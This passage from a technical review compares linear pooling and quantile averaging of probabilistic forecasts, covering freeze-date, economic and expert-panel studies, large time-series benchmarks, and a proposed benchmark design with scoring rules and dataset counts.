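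They combined a seasonal forecast with a subseasonal one. The seasonal forecast had about 150 model runs from 1 September to the end of December. The subseasonal forecast had only 11 runs, from 30 September to 15 November. Some runs ended before any freeze, so their freeze dates were known only to be later than the end of the run.

One of the methods, hazard blending, is designed for such incomplete runs. For each day it estimates the chance of a freeze, given that none has happened yet:

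λ = (ωd₁ + (1 − ω)d₂) / (ωn₁ + (1 − ω)n₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs from each source that have not yet had a freeze, and d₁ and d₂ are the numbers that freeze that day. If 9 of 90 seasonal runs and 2 of 8 subseasonal runs freeze, and ω = 0.1, the blended chance is 2.7/16.2, or about 17%, which lies between the 10% and 25% from the separate sources. Multiplying the values of 1 − λ for successive days gives the probability that no freeze has happened yet. A run that ends early counts until its last day.

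The weight ω must also reflect the different numbers of runs. With ω = 0.5, the seasonal runs would dominate because there are more of them, and the blended chance would be about 11%.

Cunen and colleagues also proposed a Gaussian pool,

G(t) = Φ( [ωΦ⁻¹(F₁(t)) + (1 − ω)Φ⁻¹(F₂(t)) − μ] / σ ).

This method converts each source's probability into a quantile of the standard normal distribution, averages the two quantiles, and converts the result back. μ corrects bias and σ corrects the spread. For example, combining N(7,1) and N(10,1) with equal weights gives a normal distribution with mean 8.5 + μ and standard deviation σ. If μ = 0 and σ = 1, the result is the quantile average.

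For the Gaussian pool, Cunen and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to each source. If both distributions have the same spread on a log scale, the pool with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is the quantile average of the log time to freeze. The study included no ordinary quantile average, so this simplified pool is the closest available comparison.

For each location and year, they fitted the combination parameters to the other 19 years. They ran the test with the original temperature forecasts and again after correcting the forecasts' mean and spread to match past observations. They measured performance with the integrated Brier score, which is equivalent to the CRPS. Lower scores are better.

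| Method | Fitted combination parameters | Corrected forecasts | Original forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past freeze dates only | – | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Seasonal forecast alone | – | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Subseasonal forecast alone | – | 0.0854 | 0.1239 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0 | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| Linear pool, fitted weight | 1 | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Gaussian pool, μ = 0 and σ = 1 | 1 | 0.0726 | 0.0838 |
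| Hazard blending | 1 | 0.0735 | 0.0829 |
| Gaussian pool | 3 | 0.0762 | 0.0772 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 3 | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |

With corrected forecasts, fitting one weight improved the linear pool by about 3%. The three-parameter pools did worse than equal weights, probably because 19 years were too few to fit them reliably. With the original forecasts, the extra parameters helped because they removed large errors. The beta-transformed pool was 19% better than equal weights in that case, and it was the only method to beat a forecast based on past freeze dates.

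The fitted linear pool and the simplified Gaussian pool were almost tied in both tests. The corrected subseasonal forecasts still tended to predict the freeze too early, and the seasonal ones too late. Pooling partly cancelled these biases, and the fitted linear pool looked well calibrated.

The two pools differed more in a simulation where both sources were calibrated and equally informative. When fitted to 1,000 years, the linear pool scored 0.0702 and the simplified Gaussian pool 0.0688. The standard deviation of the PIT values was 0.25 for the linear pool and 0.27 for the Gaussian pool, against a target of 0.29. Both pools' forecasts were too wide, but those of the Gaussian pool, which is close to quantile averaging, were less so, as the theory predicts for calibrated forecasts.

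Combining could make forecasts worse when one simulated source was much better and only 20 years of data were available for fitting. The better source alone scored 0.0776 (lower is better), compared with 0.0780 for the fitted linear pool and 0.0807 for the three-parameter Gaussian pool.

### Surveys and models of the economy

Fitted weights beat equal weights in the freeze study, but economists often find the opposite. Cunen and colleagues suggest that combining may improve weather forecasts more than economic ones because weather forecasts come from physical models, whereas economic forecasts usually come from statistical models of past data.

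Direct comparisons of the two averages in economics have favoured the quantile average. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared them using forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and found that the quantile average did better whether the linear pool was too wide or too narrow.

Respondents to this survey give probabilities for ranges of growth or inflation. The linear pool can average these probabilities directly, but a quantile average requires assuming how each respondent's probability is spread within a range.

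Using simulations and several models' forecasts of Italian GDP, Busetti found that the quantile average does better when the individual forecasts have large biases.

### Panels of experts

The strongest evidence against quantile averaging comes from expert panels. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts, on subjects such as ice sheets, volcanic eruptions and carp in Lake Erie. Each panel had 4 to 48 experts, who answered the questions of interest and 7 to 21 calibration questions from their field, for which the researchers knew the true values.

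Experts in such studies typically state their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question. If they are calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest quantile. Let sᵢ be the observed share in each range and pᵢ the expected share. For n questions, the test statistic is

2n Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ/pᵢ),

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the forecasts are calibrated and the questions independent. The p-value, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, is the probability that a calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly by chance.

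Suppose there are ten questions. If two true values fall below the lowest quantile, two above the highest and three in each of the two middle ranges, the p-value is about 0.10, so the test does not reject calibration at the 5% level even though the 90% intervals contained only 60% of the true values. If three fall below, three above and two in each middle range, the p-value is about 0.002 and the test rejects calibration.

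Cooke applied the test to an equally weighted linear pool, an equally weighted quantile average and a performance-weighted pool. The performance-weighted pool gives more weight to experts with high statistical accuracy and informative forecasts, which concentrate probability in a small part of the plausible range.

| | Equal linear pool | Quantile average | Performance-weighted pool |
|---|---|---|---|
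| Rejected at the 5% level | 2 of 49 | 28 of 49 | 3 of 49 |
| Rejected at the 0.1% level | 1 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 1 of 49 |
| Mean statistical accuracy | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Mean informativeness | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

The test would reject two or three of 49 calibrated combinations at the 5% level by chance, so chance cannot explain its 28 rejections of the quantile average. Most of the experts were miscalibrated, with the test rejecting about three quarters of them, so the pool's extra width was useful. The comparison makes performance weighting look better than it is, because the same calibration questions determined both the weights and the scores.

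The test also favours wide forecasts, because a few questions can reveal overconfidence but not underconfidence. If a forecaster's intervals are so wide that all ten true values fall inside them, five on each side of the median, the p-value is 0.55. Rejecting calibration at the 5% level would take 38 questions with this pattern, and no panel had more than 21. The pool's two rejections therefore don't show that it had the right width.

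Multiplying statistical accuracy by informativeness gives some credit for narrow forecasts. On this combined score, the equal pool beat the quantile average in 33 studies, lost in 15 and tied in one. But statistical accuracy can differ between methods by many orders of magnitude, so it largely determines the result. The CRPS balances width and accuracy differently and might not give the same ranking.

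The quantile average's median forecasts were also less accurate, which width does not explain. Cooke reports that the geometric mean of the medians' errors, relative to the true values, was 0.43 for the equal pool and 0.63 for the average of the experts' medians. One reason may be that experts sometimes differ by orders of magnitude. If three medians are 1, 10 and 1,000, their average is 337, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 22. The quantile average thus depends on the scale the analyst chooses, while the linear pool gives the same probabilities on either scale.

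It was hard to tell in advance when quantile averaging would fail. In a study of oil forecasts, its statistical accuracy was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.88 for the equal pool. In a study of IQ and earnings, quantile averaging scored 0.45 and the equal pool 0.70. The experts' forecasts were about equally informative in the two studies, and their intervals failed to overlap in both, so the difference in results came from where the true values fell.

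Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation. Suppose experts estimate how wide a pollution plume will be 10 km and 20 km downwind, and an analyst needs a distribution for 15 km. A linear pool of the two distributions can be more uncertain than the one for 20 km, although uncertainty should normally grow with distance. The quantile average gives a distribution between the two.

### Comparing the results

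The table summarizes the results by field. The winner is the better of the two averages, except where a study did not include a quantile average.

| Field | Number of components | Dispersion of components | Score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated normal outcomes, normal networks | 2–40 | Calibrated | CRPS | Quantile average |
| Simulated skewed outcomes, normal networks | 2–40 | Miscalibrated, with the wrong shape | CRPS | Linear pool |
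| Wind gusts, neural networks | 2–40 | Varied by network type | CRPS | Quantile average |
| Twelve data sets, neural networks | 2–20 | Overconfident | CRPS | Linear pool more often |
| Twelve data sets, neural networks | 2–20 | Calibrated or underconfident | CRPS | Quantile average more often |
| Wind speed | 2 | Already corrected | CRPS | One-step mixture; other pools nearly tied |
| Freeze dates | 2 | Corrected, with opposite biases left | Integrated Brier score | Fitted linear pool, barely ahead of the simplified Gaussian pool |
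| US growth and inflation | Changing survey panel | Pool too wide in some cases, too narrow in others | Proper scoring rules | Quantile average |
| Expert panels | 4–48 | Mostly miscalibrated | Calibration test | Linear pool |

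## What have the largest benchmarks measured, and what do they leave out?

Most comparisons so far come from a single field and cover a few dozen series or panels. Machine learning researchers test forecasting methods on much larger collections, with tens of thousands of series from retail, energy, transport and other fields. These benchmarks are good evidence on how to choose weights, but provide much less evidence on whether to average probabilities or quantiles.

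### A test of 33 combination methods

In *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) compared 33 ways to combine the forecasts of 11 base models on 50 datasets. The base models ranged from exponential smoothing to neural networks and included Chronos-Bolt, which was pretrained on a large collection of series. They report a total of about 90,000 series, but their counts for the individual datasets add up to about 73,000. More than three quarters of those come from the M4 competition, but each dataset counts equally in the main results.

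Every base model supplied nine quantiles, from the 10% to the 90% level in steps of ten points. The score was twice the average quantile score over these levels, divided by the series' average past change from one season to the next. This scaling makes series with different units comparable. Bosch and colleagues then divided each method's score by the score of the median of the quantiles and took the geometric mean of these ratios across datasets.

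The table shows the best-ranked method of each type. The fourth column comes from a second test that excluded the five strongest base models, and the fifth from a test of point forecasts.

| Method | Relative error | Datasets where it was best | Relative error, six weaker models | Relative error, point forecasts | Median extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.000 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 s |
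| Best single model on past data | 1.001 | 9 | 1.058 | 1.026 | 2 s |
| Performance-based average | 0.963 | 3 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 2 s |
| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 4 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 11 s |
| Linear model | 0.947 | 3 | 0.978 | 0.975 | 11 s |
| Nonlinear model | 1.011 | 4 | 1.002 | 1.033 | 27 s |
| Best single combination on past data | 0.973 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 484 s |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 20 | 0.947 | 0.954 | 721 s |

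Performance-based averages give more weight to models with smaller past errors. Greedy selection runs for 100 rounds, each time adding the model that most improves the combination's past score. A model chosen in 30 rounds therefore gets a weight of 30%. The best linear model for distributions had a separate weight for each base model at each quantile level. The nonlinear model used decision trees with all the base models' quantiles as inputs.

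In multi-layer stacking, 14 methods each combine the 11 forecasts, and greedy selection then weights the 14 results. The researchers set aside five successive windows of past data, fitted the 14 methods on the first four and chose the final weights on the fifth. They then refitted the 14 methods on all five windows.

Multi-layer stacking was the best method on 20 of the 50 datasets, but its average error was only 0.2% lower than the linear model's, and it took over 60 times as long to train. Its advantage grew to about 3% with the six weaker base models. It tended to do poorly on the 11 datasets where the results of the 14 methods differed most.

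Bosch and colleagues regard these results as evidence against the combination puzzle, the finding that simple averages often beat fitted weights. Their linear model beat the median by 5.3%, but it had far more data than most economic studies have. For the monthly M4 series, the researchers could fit 99 weights to 32,436 series, with 18 months in each of five windows, or about 2.9 million outcomes. A survey of forecasters might provide 100 quarters. Even if many of the M4 outcomes are correlated, estimation error should be small. The results therefore fit the usual explanation of the puzzle, which is that simple averages win when the weights are estimated with too much error.

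Choosing one model by its past score did no better than the median, and the nonlinear model did slightly worse. Without the five strongest base models, the gain from performance-based weights fell from 3.7% to 0.6%, which suggests that much of the gain came from moving weight towards a few much better models.

The reported gains may be somewhat too large. The linear model in the table is the best of 18 variants, picked by their ranks on the test data. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (Olivares, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a small version of Chronos-Bolt had trained on M4 data. If the version that Bosch and colleagues used had trained on their test data, the fitted weights would have favoured it too much. The linear model still beat the median by 2.2% in the test that excluded Chronos-Bolt.

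### Why the test can't compare the two averages

All 33 methods take quantiles as inputs and return quantiles, and none averages the CDFs. The methods include the equally weighted quantile average, but the summary results omit it because it ranked behind the median. The median does not distinguish between the two approaches, because with 11 continuous forecasts the median of the CDFs and the median of the quantiles give the same distribution.

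A linear model with flexible weights can't substitute for the linear pool either. Suppose two models forecast hospital admissions, in thousands, as N(7,1) and N(10,1). The 90% quantile of their equally weighted pool is 10.84. A weighted average of their own 90% quantiles, 8.28 and 11.28, equals this if the second model gets about 85% of the weight. But if the models swap forecasts the following week, the pool's quantile is still 10.84, while the weighted average falls to 8.72. In the upper tail, the pool in effect gives more weight to whichever forecast is higher, which fixed weights can't do. A nonlinear model could learn such a rule, but its score would not show how well the pool performs.

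### What nine quantiles leave out

A score based on nine quantiles doesn't depend on the rest of the forecast. Suppose one forecast is normal, with a mean of 8,500 admissions and a standard deviation of 1,000. A second forecast is identical up to its 90% quantile, at 9,782 admissions, but has an exponential tail above it, where outcomes exceed that quantile by 3,000 admissions on average. All nine quantiles are the same, so both forecasts get the same benchmark score whatever the outcome. The table omits the scaling by past changes and gives all scores except the log score in admissions.

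| | Normal tail | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 99% quantile | 10,826 | 16,689 |
| Chance of more than 15,000 admissions | 4 in 100 billion | 1.8% |
| Nine-quantile score if the outcome is 8,500 | 247 | 247 |
| CRPS if the outcome is 8,500 | 234 | 246 |
| Nine-quantile score if the outcome is 15,000 | 6,102 | 6,102 |
| CRPS if the outcome is 15,000 | 5,936 | 5,548 |
| Log score if the outcome is 15,000 | −22.0 | −5.1 |

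The forecasts' CRPS values differ by only about 7%, even when the outcome is extreme. Their log scores differ sharply, but calculating a log score from nine quantiles requires assuming a density.

The missing levels matter when choosing between the linear pool and the quantile average, because the two often differ most in the tails. For the COVID-19 forecasts, a score that stopped at the 90% level would probably have captured most of the pool's advantage near the centre but missed much of the quantile average's advantage in the right tail.

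Separate quantiles for each date also don't describe how the dates vary together. If admissions in each of two weeks, in thousands, follow N(8.5,1), the 90% quantile of the two-week total is 18,812 when the weeks are independent and 19,563 when they are perfectly correlated. A hospital can't calculate that quantile from the weekly quantiles alone, whichever averaging method produced them.

### How other large exercises combine forecasts

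Entrants in the M competitions could choose both their models and their method of combining them. In M4, they submitted point forecasts for 100,000 series and could add 95% intervals. In the uncertainty part of M5, they submitted nine quantiles of Walmart sales, from the 0.5% to the 99.5% level, which covered much more of the tails. Combinations did well in these competitions, but the rankings can't show how much of that was due to the combination rule and how much to the models it combined.

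Later tests on the same kind of data also support combining. Olivares and colleagues used 15 datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism competitions, with over 100,000 series. Either a simple combination of statistical models or a single, automatically chosen one had the lowest error on 11 of the datasets. They compared these methods with large pretrained models but did not compare different ways of combining.

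In *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025) studied combinations of small pretrained models. They trained a general model for 200,000 steps, then made specialists by training copies of it for another 1,000 steps on one kind of data, such as hourly or monthly. For each new dataset, they either chose the best model on a validation window or used greedy selection to weight the models' quantiles. The portfolio used four million parameters at a time and performed about as well as single models with 200 to 500 million.

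Combining the specialists was only slightly better than selecting one, whereas greedy selection beat model selection by about 5% in the 50-dataset test. One likely reason is that the specialists shared an architecture and most of their training, so their errors were less likely to cancel. Kayaalp and colleagues also generally used one validation window, while Bosch and colleagues used five.

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) is a smaller but detailed benchmark. It tested 24 forecasting configurations on 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, with 54,720 forecasts per configuration. Two were equally weighted quantile averages, and none was a linear pool. For forecasts up to a week ahead, the quantile average of seven models without weather data had a scaled CRPS of 0.531, just behind the best single model's 0.528. For forecasts up to 30 days ahead, the two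 quantile averages had the best scores.

The interval widths hint at how a linear pool would have performed. At the one-week horizon, the seven models' 80% intervals were 17.8 kWh wide on average. The quantile average's interval was equally wide, because averaging quantiles also averages interval widths, and it contained 81% of outcomes. A linear pool's interval would probably have been wider, but the quantile average showed no overconfidence for the extra width to correct.

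Neupane also approximates the CRPS by averaging quantile scores over nine levels, and says the result is slightly too low. For a calibrated standard normal forecast, however, the approximation is too high (0.617, compared with an exact value of 0.564), because it omits the outer levels, where expected quantile scores are smallest. The size of the error depends on the forecast, so it can affect comparisons.

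GIFT-Eval is a widely used benchmark for pretrained models. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) describes it as 55 datasets from seven domains, with the CRPS approximated from a finite set of quantiles. The GIFT-Eval leaderboard ranks complete systems, many of which combine several models. The top entry in May 2026 was a combination from *Toto 2.0* (2026), which used decision trees to choose the weights. The Toto models received 39% of the weight on average, and Chronos-2, another pretrained model, received 32%.

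Some entries do pool probabilities. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranked third in September 2026 by the accuracy of its point forecasts. The system predicts how well each of eight models will do, converts those predictions into weights and uses them to pool the models' CDFs. It then blends the result with the Toto combination, and a language model shifts the final forecast up or down. Because the ranking reflects all these steps together, it does not show how much the pooling helped.

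A similar benchmark, fev-bench, has 100 tasks. *A Verifier from the Past* (Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes fev-bench results with the arithmetic mean of scaled scores, so tasks with large scaled errors count most. GIFT-Eval uses the geometric mean of ratios to a simple seasonal forecast, which gives each configuration equal weight. In the COVID-19 data, a similar difference in how scores were aggregated changed which way of averaging forecasts performed better.

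| Exercise | Size | Form of forecast | Score for distributions | Combination rules | Both averages compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch and colleagues | 50 datasets | Nine quantiles, 10% to 90% | Scaled quantile score | 33, all using quantiles | No |
| M4 competition | 100,000 series | Point forecast, optional 95% interval | Scaled interval score | Entrants' choice | Not separately from the models |
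| M5 uncertainty competition | 42,840 series | Nine quantiles, 0.5% to 99.5% | Weighted, scaled quantile score | Entrants' choice | Not separately from the models |
| GIFT-Eval | 97 configurations, 371,330 forecast windows | Quantiles | Weighted quantile score | Entrants' choice | Yes, by Choudhry and colleagues |
| fev-bench | 100 tasks | Quantiles | Scaled quantile score | Entrants' choice | Not separately from the models |
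| Kayaalp and colleagues | Two benchmarks, including GIFT-Eval | Quantiles | Weighted quantile score | Greedy weights or one model | No |
| Neupane | 38 homes, 54,720 forecasts per configuration | Nine quantiles, 10% to 90% | Scaled approximation of the CRPS | Equal quantile average | No |

### A direct comparison on GIFT-Eval

Choudhry and colleagues compared the two averages on all 97 GIFT-Eval configurations, but all the forecasts they combined came from a single model. They altered the history the model received, for example by cutting off older data or replacing values with step-to-step changes, and then converted each forecast back to the original scale. After testing about 50 such alterations on past data, they kept up to three that beat the unaltered forecast and weighted all the forecasts equally.

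With Chronos-2 as the model, the two averages scored almost the same. The scores below are relative to the simple seasonal forecast, and lower is better.

| | Approximate CRPS | Point forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered forecast | 0.4830 | 0.7043 |
| Quantile average | 0.4780 | 0.6978 |
| Linear pool | 0.4778 | 0.6975 |

Combining forecasts improved the approximate CRPS by about 1%, and the choice of average changed it by only 0.04%. Forecasts from one model may differ less in location than forecasts from independently built models, in which case the choice of average would matter less. The widths of forecasts from one model could still differ greatly. In a subset of 15 configurations, forecasting changes and adding them up made the intervals at least eight times as wide.

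The comparison also required CDFs, which the researchers rebuilt from nine quantiles. They connected neighbouring quantiles with straight lines and extended the last line at each end until it reached a probability of 0 or 1. For N(8.5,1), in thousands of admissions, the rebuilt CDF gives no chance of more than 10,221 admissions, although the true distribution gives a 4.3% chance.

Cutting off the tails in this way can change the pool even at the nine levels the benchmark scores. In the earlier example of two forecasts with a mean of 8,500 and standard deviations of 1,000 and 2,000, the exact 90% quantile is 10,399 for their equal pool and 10,422 for their quantile average, a difference of 23 admissions. Rebuilding the CDFs from nine quantiles lowers the pool's 90% quantile to about 10,209, an error of about 190 admissions, or eight times the difference the comparison is meant to measure.

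Choudhry and colleagues point out that the linear pool's CRPS guarantee need not hold after they convert the pool back to nine quantiles for scoring. The quantile average keeps its guarantee, which holds at each quantile level separately.

They also tried using the pool when the forecasts disagreed strongly and the quantile average otherwise. With this switching, point forecasts were at least as accurate as the unaltered model's in 67% of configurations, compared with 61% when they always used the pool, but the average improvement was smaller. The switching version also selected its components by quantile score instead of point forecast error, so the results don't show the effect of switching alone.

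## What would a benchmark need in order to settle the choice?

Most large benchmarks keep only a few quantiles of each forecast, and they never deliberately vary how overconfident or how similar the component forecasts are. Storing the full distributions would mainly take more disk space, but varying overconfidence and similarity would require a different experimental design. Reliable answers would also require more datasets than current benchmarks contain.

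### The same forecasts for every method

Organizers should run each component model once, freeze its forecasts and apply every combination method to the same files. Any difference in scores then comes from how the forecasts were combined.

Frozen forecasts also make it easier to handle leakage, which occurs when a pretrained model has already seen the test data. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) replaces a leaking model's scores with those of another model, because dropping the affected tasks for everyone would shrink the benchmark as submissions accumulate. With a fixed set of components, organizers can instead leave a leaking model out of the affected tasks. Keeping it in could bias the comparison, because leakage makes the model's errors smaller. If its stated spread doesn't shrink as much, the model looks underconfident, which favours the quantile average.

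Sampled paths, each covering all the forecast dates, are the most flexible form to store. Perez-Diaz and colleagues show that paths can be converted to quantiles, parameters or point forecasts without assumptions about how values on different dates vary together, but converting any of these back to paths requires such assumptions.

The storage needed is manageable. The test by Bosch and colleagues had about 90,000 series and 11 models, so forecasting each of the next 24 steps would produce about 23.76 million distributions. The table shows the space they would need at 4 bytes per number.

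| Stored form | Numbers per distribution | Total size | Exact density | Joint paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal parameters | 2 | 0.2 GB | Yes | No |
| Nine quantiles | 9 | 0.9 GB | No | No |
| Mixture of five normals | 15 | 1.4 GB | Yes | No |
| CDF at 200 values | 200 | 19 GB | No | No |
| 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 95 GB | No | Yes |

*Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich, 2023) proposes mixtures as a format for collaborative forecasting. Mixtures are compact and can take many shapes, and a linear pool of mixtures is itself a mixture. But a separate mixture for each date doesn't record how outcomes on different dates depend on one another. The best archive would hold sampled paths for every model, plus parameters for those that have them.

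These sizes are for one forecast date, and ten dates would take ten times as much space. Shchur and colleagues limit this growth by using up to 20 dates for datasets with fewer than 10 series, but only one for those with more than 2,000. The archive should also use a compact binary format. Wadsworth and colleagues report that the COVID-19 hub's repository held 85 million forecasts in 11.7 GB, or about 138 bytes each, and at that size per sample the 95 GB would become 3.3 TB.

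### Conditions that vary on purpose

In theory, the better average depends on how overconfident the components are, how much they disagree and how many there are. Organizers can vary these conditions using the stored forecasts, without running any model again:

- To change the dispersion, they can stretch or shrink every forecast around its median.
- To change the number of components, they can combine random subsets of two, four or eight models.
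- To change the dependence between errors, they can compare four neural networks with a set containing one neural network, one statistical model, one tree-based model and one pretrained model.
- To change the length of history, they can let the fitted methods use only the last 20, 100 or 500 outcomes.

We never know the true distribution behind real data, so the benchmark also needs simulations, as in the freeze study by Cunen and colleagues. Simulations can also vary the correlation between errors while holding their size fixed, which is hard to do with real models.

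This would test the theory as well as rank the methods. In the earlier example of four models with a squared error of 4 and an error correlation of 0.5, the linear pool should overtake the quantile average on the CRPS when each model's stated variance falls to between 1.6 and 1. Researchers could find where this happens in practice by narrowing real forecasts step by step. If the pool overtakes earlier than the theory predicts, one possible reason is that disagreement helps to predict the size of the errors, which the simple model rules out.

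Krüger's results suggest two more uses for the stored forecasts. First, the benchmark could check its software, because the pool's CRPS must equal the components' average CRPS minus their disagreement. Any gap larger than rounding error would mean there is a mistake in the software or in how it rebuilds the distributions. Second, the benchmark could add a copy of one model and measure how much history fitted weights need before they beat equal ones. Equal weights are the best fixed weights for a pool if all components have the same expected score and every pair has the same expected divergence, but adding the copy breaks the second condition.

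### Which methods to compare

Any benchmark should include the equally weighted linear pool and the equally weighted quantile average as baselines, and apply the same adjustments to both: fitted weights, a fitted factor that rescales the result, or both together. This gives eight methods, including the baselines. If only the pool were adjusted, a difference in performance could come from either the adjustment or the type of average.

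The median, trimmed pools, beta-transformed pools and angular averaging could follow. So could Krüger's method, which lets the weights respond to current disagreement among the forecasts. It predicts each component's score from the divergences between pairs of forecasts and from each forecast's stated uncertainty. With 11 models, this gives 66 predictors, so the method limits overfitting by running a separate regression on each predictor and averaging the predictions.

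### Scores and sampling error

The CRPS should be the main score because it works for every stored form in the table that describes a full distribution. However, samples score slightly worse than the distribution they come from. Replacing a distribution with m random draws raises its expected CRPS by 1/m of its entropy, an increase of 1% for a calibrated forecast with 100 draws. A pool of 11 such forecasts has 1,100 draws, so its expected CRPS rises by only about 0.1%. Combining would therefore appear to improve accuracy by almost 1% just because the pool has more draws. With 1,000 draws per model, this effect is negligible.

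The log score is harder to calculate because samples have no density. Wadsworth and colleagues describe two common approximations. One fits a normal distribution to the samples, which would erase the differences in shape between the two averages. The other, kernel smoothing, replaces each sample with a small hump and adds them up.

Smoothing widens the forecast. If the humps are normal with standard deviation h, they add h² to the variance on average. A common rule sets h to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the draws, divided by the fifth root of their number. For a normal forecast, that choice increases the variance by about 18% with 100 draws and 7% with 1,000.

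The same rule smooths the pool more than the quantile average, because disagreement between the forecasts increases the pool's standard deviation. With forecasts of N(7,1) and N(10,1), in thousands of admissions, and 1,000 draws from each, the rule gives h = 0.42 for the pool and 0.27 for the quantile average. If the outcome is 8.5, smoothing partly fills the dip between the pool's two peaks and raises its log score from −2.04 to about −1.96, but lowers the quantile average's score from −0.92 to about −0.95.

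In the tails, the smoothed score depends heavily on chance. For an outcome four standard deviations above the centre of a normal forecast, the exact log score is −8.9. With 1,000 draws, the highest draw is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the centre, which gives a smoothed score of about −11. If the highest draw is only 2.8 standard deviations above the centre, the smoothed score is about −16.5. Researchers should therefore calculate log scores only for forecasts with exact densities.

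Calibration checks would show whether a method won because of the width of its predictive distributions. Researchers should examine PIT histograms and interval coverage separately for each dataset and forecast horizon, because opposite errors can cancel out in a combined histogram.

### Scoring the tails

A hospital that cares mainly about surges might want to score only the weeks with extreme admissions. But that rewards forecasters who always predict a surge. A threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem by scoring every week but counting only the part of the distribution above a threshold t:

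∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, with x running from t to infinity.

Suppose the threshold is 11,000 admissions and the two forecasts, in thousands of admissions, are N(7,1) and N(10,1). Their pool gives a 7.9% chance of exceeding the threshold, and their quantile average gives 0.6%. Lower scores are better. If admissions stay at or below the threshold, the pool scores 1.8 admissions and the quantile average scores almost zero. If there are 12,000 admissions, the pool scores 927 and the quantile average scores 996.

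If every surge brought exactly 12,000 admissions, the pool would score better on average only when surges occurred in more than about 2.5% of weeks. Scoring only the surge weeks would favour the pool however rare surges were.

### Scoring joint paths

The linear pool can combine whole paths from different models by mixing them. Averaging quantiles separately for each date does not produce paths, so the analyst needs a further step. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe one, ensemble copula coupling, which arranges the values for each date in the same rank order as a reference set of paths.

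For example, suppose the averaged values are 6, 8 and 10 for week one and 7, 9 and 11 for week two. If one reference path has the lowest value in week one and the highest in week two, the matching new path is 6, then 11. The result depends on the reference paths, so every method that uses this step should use the same ones.

Two scores can judge the paths. The energy score replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between whole paths. The variogram score looks at how much the values change between dates:

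Σ wₛₜ (|yₛ − yₜ| − E|Xₛ − Xₜ|)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of dates, X is a path drawn from the forecast, y is the observed path and the weights wₛₜ set the importance of each pair.

Suppose two consecutive weeks always have the same number of admissions, which follows N(8.5,1). One forecast correctly treats the weeks as perfectly correlated, and the other treats them as independent. The table shows the expected scores in thousands of admissions, except for the variogram score, which is in squared units.

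| | Correct dependence | Independent weeks |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS for each week | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Energy score | 0.798 | 0.857 |
| Variogram score, one pair with weight 1 | 0 | 1.27 |

The CRPS can't distinguish the two forecasts, and the variogram score separates them most clearly. But the variogram score would stay the same if both weeks' forecasts were 3,000 admissions too high, so the benchmark needs the energy score as well.

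### How many datasets are enough?

Fitted methods should make forecasts on a series of dates, using only the outcomes available at each date. With four-week-ahead forecasts, the most recent forecast they can learn from is already four weeks old. The archive also has to keep the data as first reported.

A benchmark with many series can look more informative than it is. If the score differences on n series have equal variance and a correlation of r between each pair, they carry as much information about the average difference as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent series. With 10,000 series and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 20. Researchers should therefore treat each dataset as one observation. Shchur and colleagues do something similar when they estimate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks 1,000 times, keeping each task's scores for all models together.

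The number of datasets needed depends on how much the difference between the two averages varies. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the approximate number is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / difference)²,

where SD is the standard deviation of the relative difference across datasets. If it is 10%, detecting an average advantage of 2% takes about 196 datasets, and detecting 1% takes 784. With 50 datasets, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 4%, and with the 96 in fev-bench it is about 2.9%. The standard deviation of 10% is hypothetical, so organizers should estimate it in a pilot study.

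Testing more dates on the same datasets helps less than adding datasets. Suppose the 10% combines 8% real variation between datasets with 6% measurement noise, since 8² + 6² = 10². Four times as many independent forecast dates would halve the noise and reduce the number of datasets needed to detect a 2% advantage from 196 to about 143. Even with no noise, the test would need about 125 datasets.

Varying the conditions within each dataset can reduce the number of datasets needed by far more. Suppose researchers want to know whether overconfidence shifts the difference between the averages by 2 percentage points. Comparing two separate groups of datasets would take about 784 datasets in total. If they instead change the dispersion of the forecasts in every dataset, they need about 49, provided the resulting shift has a standard deviation of 5% across datasets.

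### What existing projects could supply

Forecast hubs already have much of the necessary software. Shandross and colleagues report that in 2024–25 more than a dozen hubs used the Hubverse, a set of shared data standards and tools. Hubverse's *Model output* allows quantiles, CDF values, category probabilities and samples, but only samples can record dependence between dates or places. Under Hubverse's *Sample output type*, organizers can set the number of samples and which dates or places each sample must cover jointly. One example requires exactly 100 samples, so only about one would fall above the 99% quantile.

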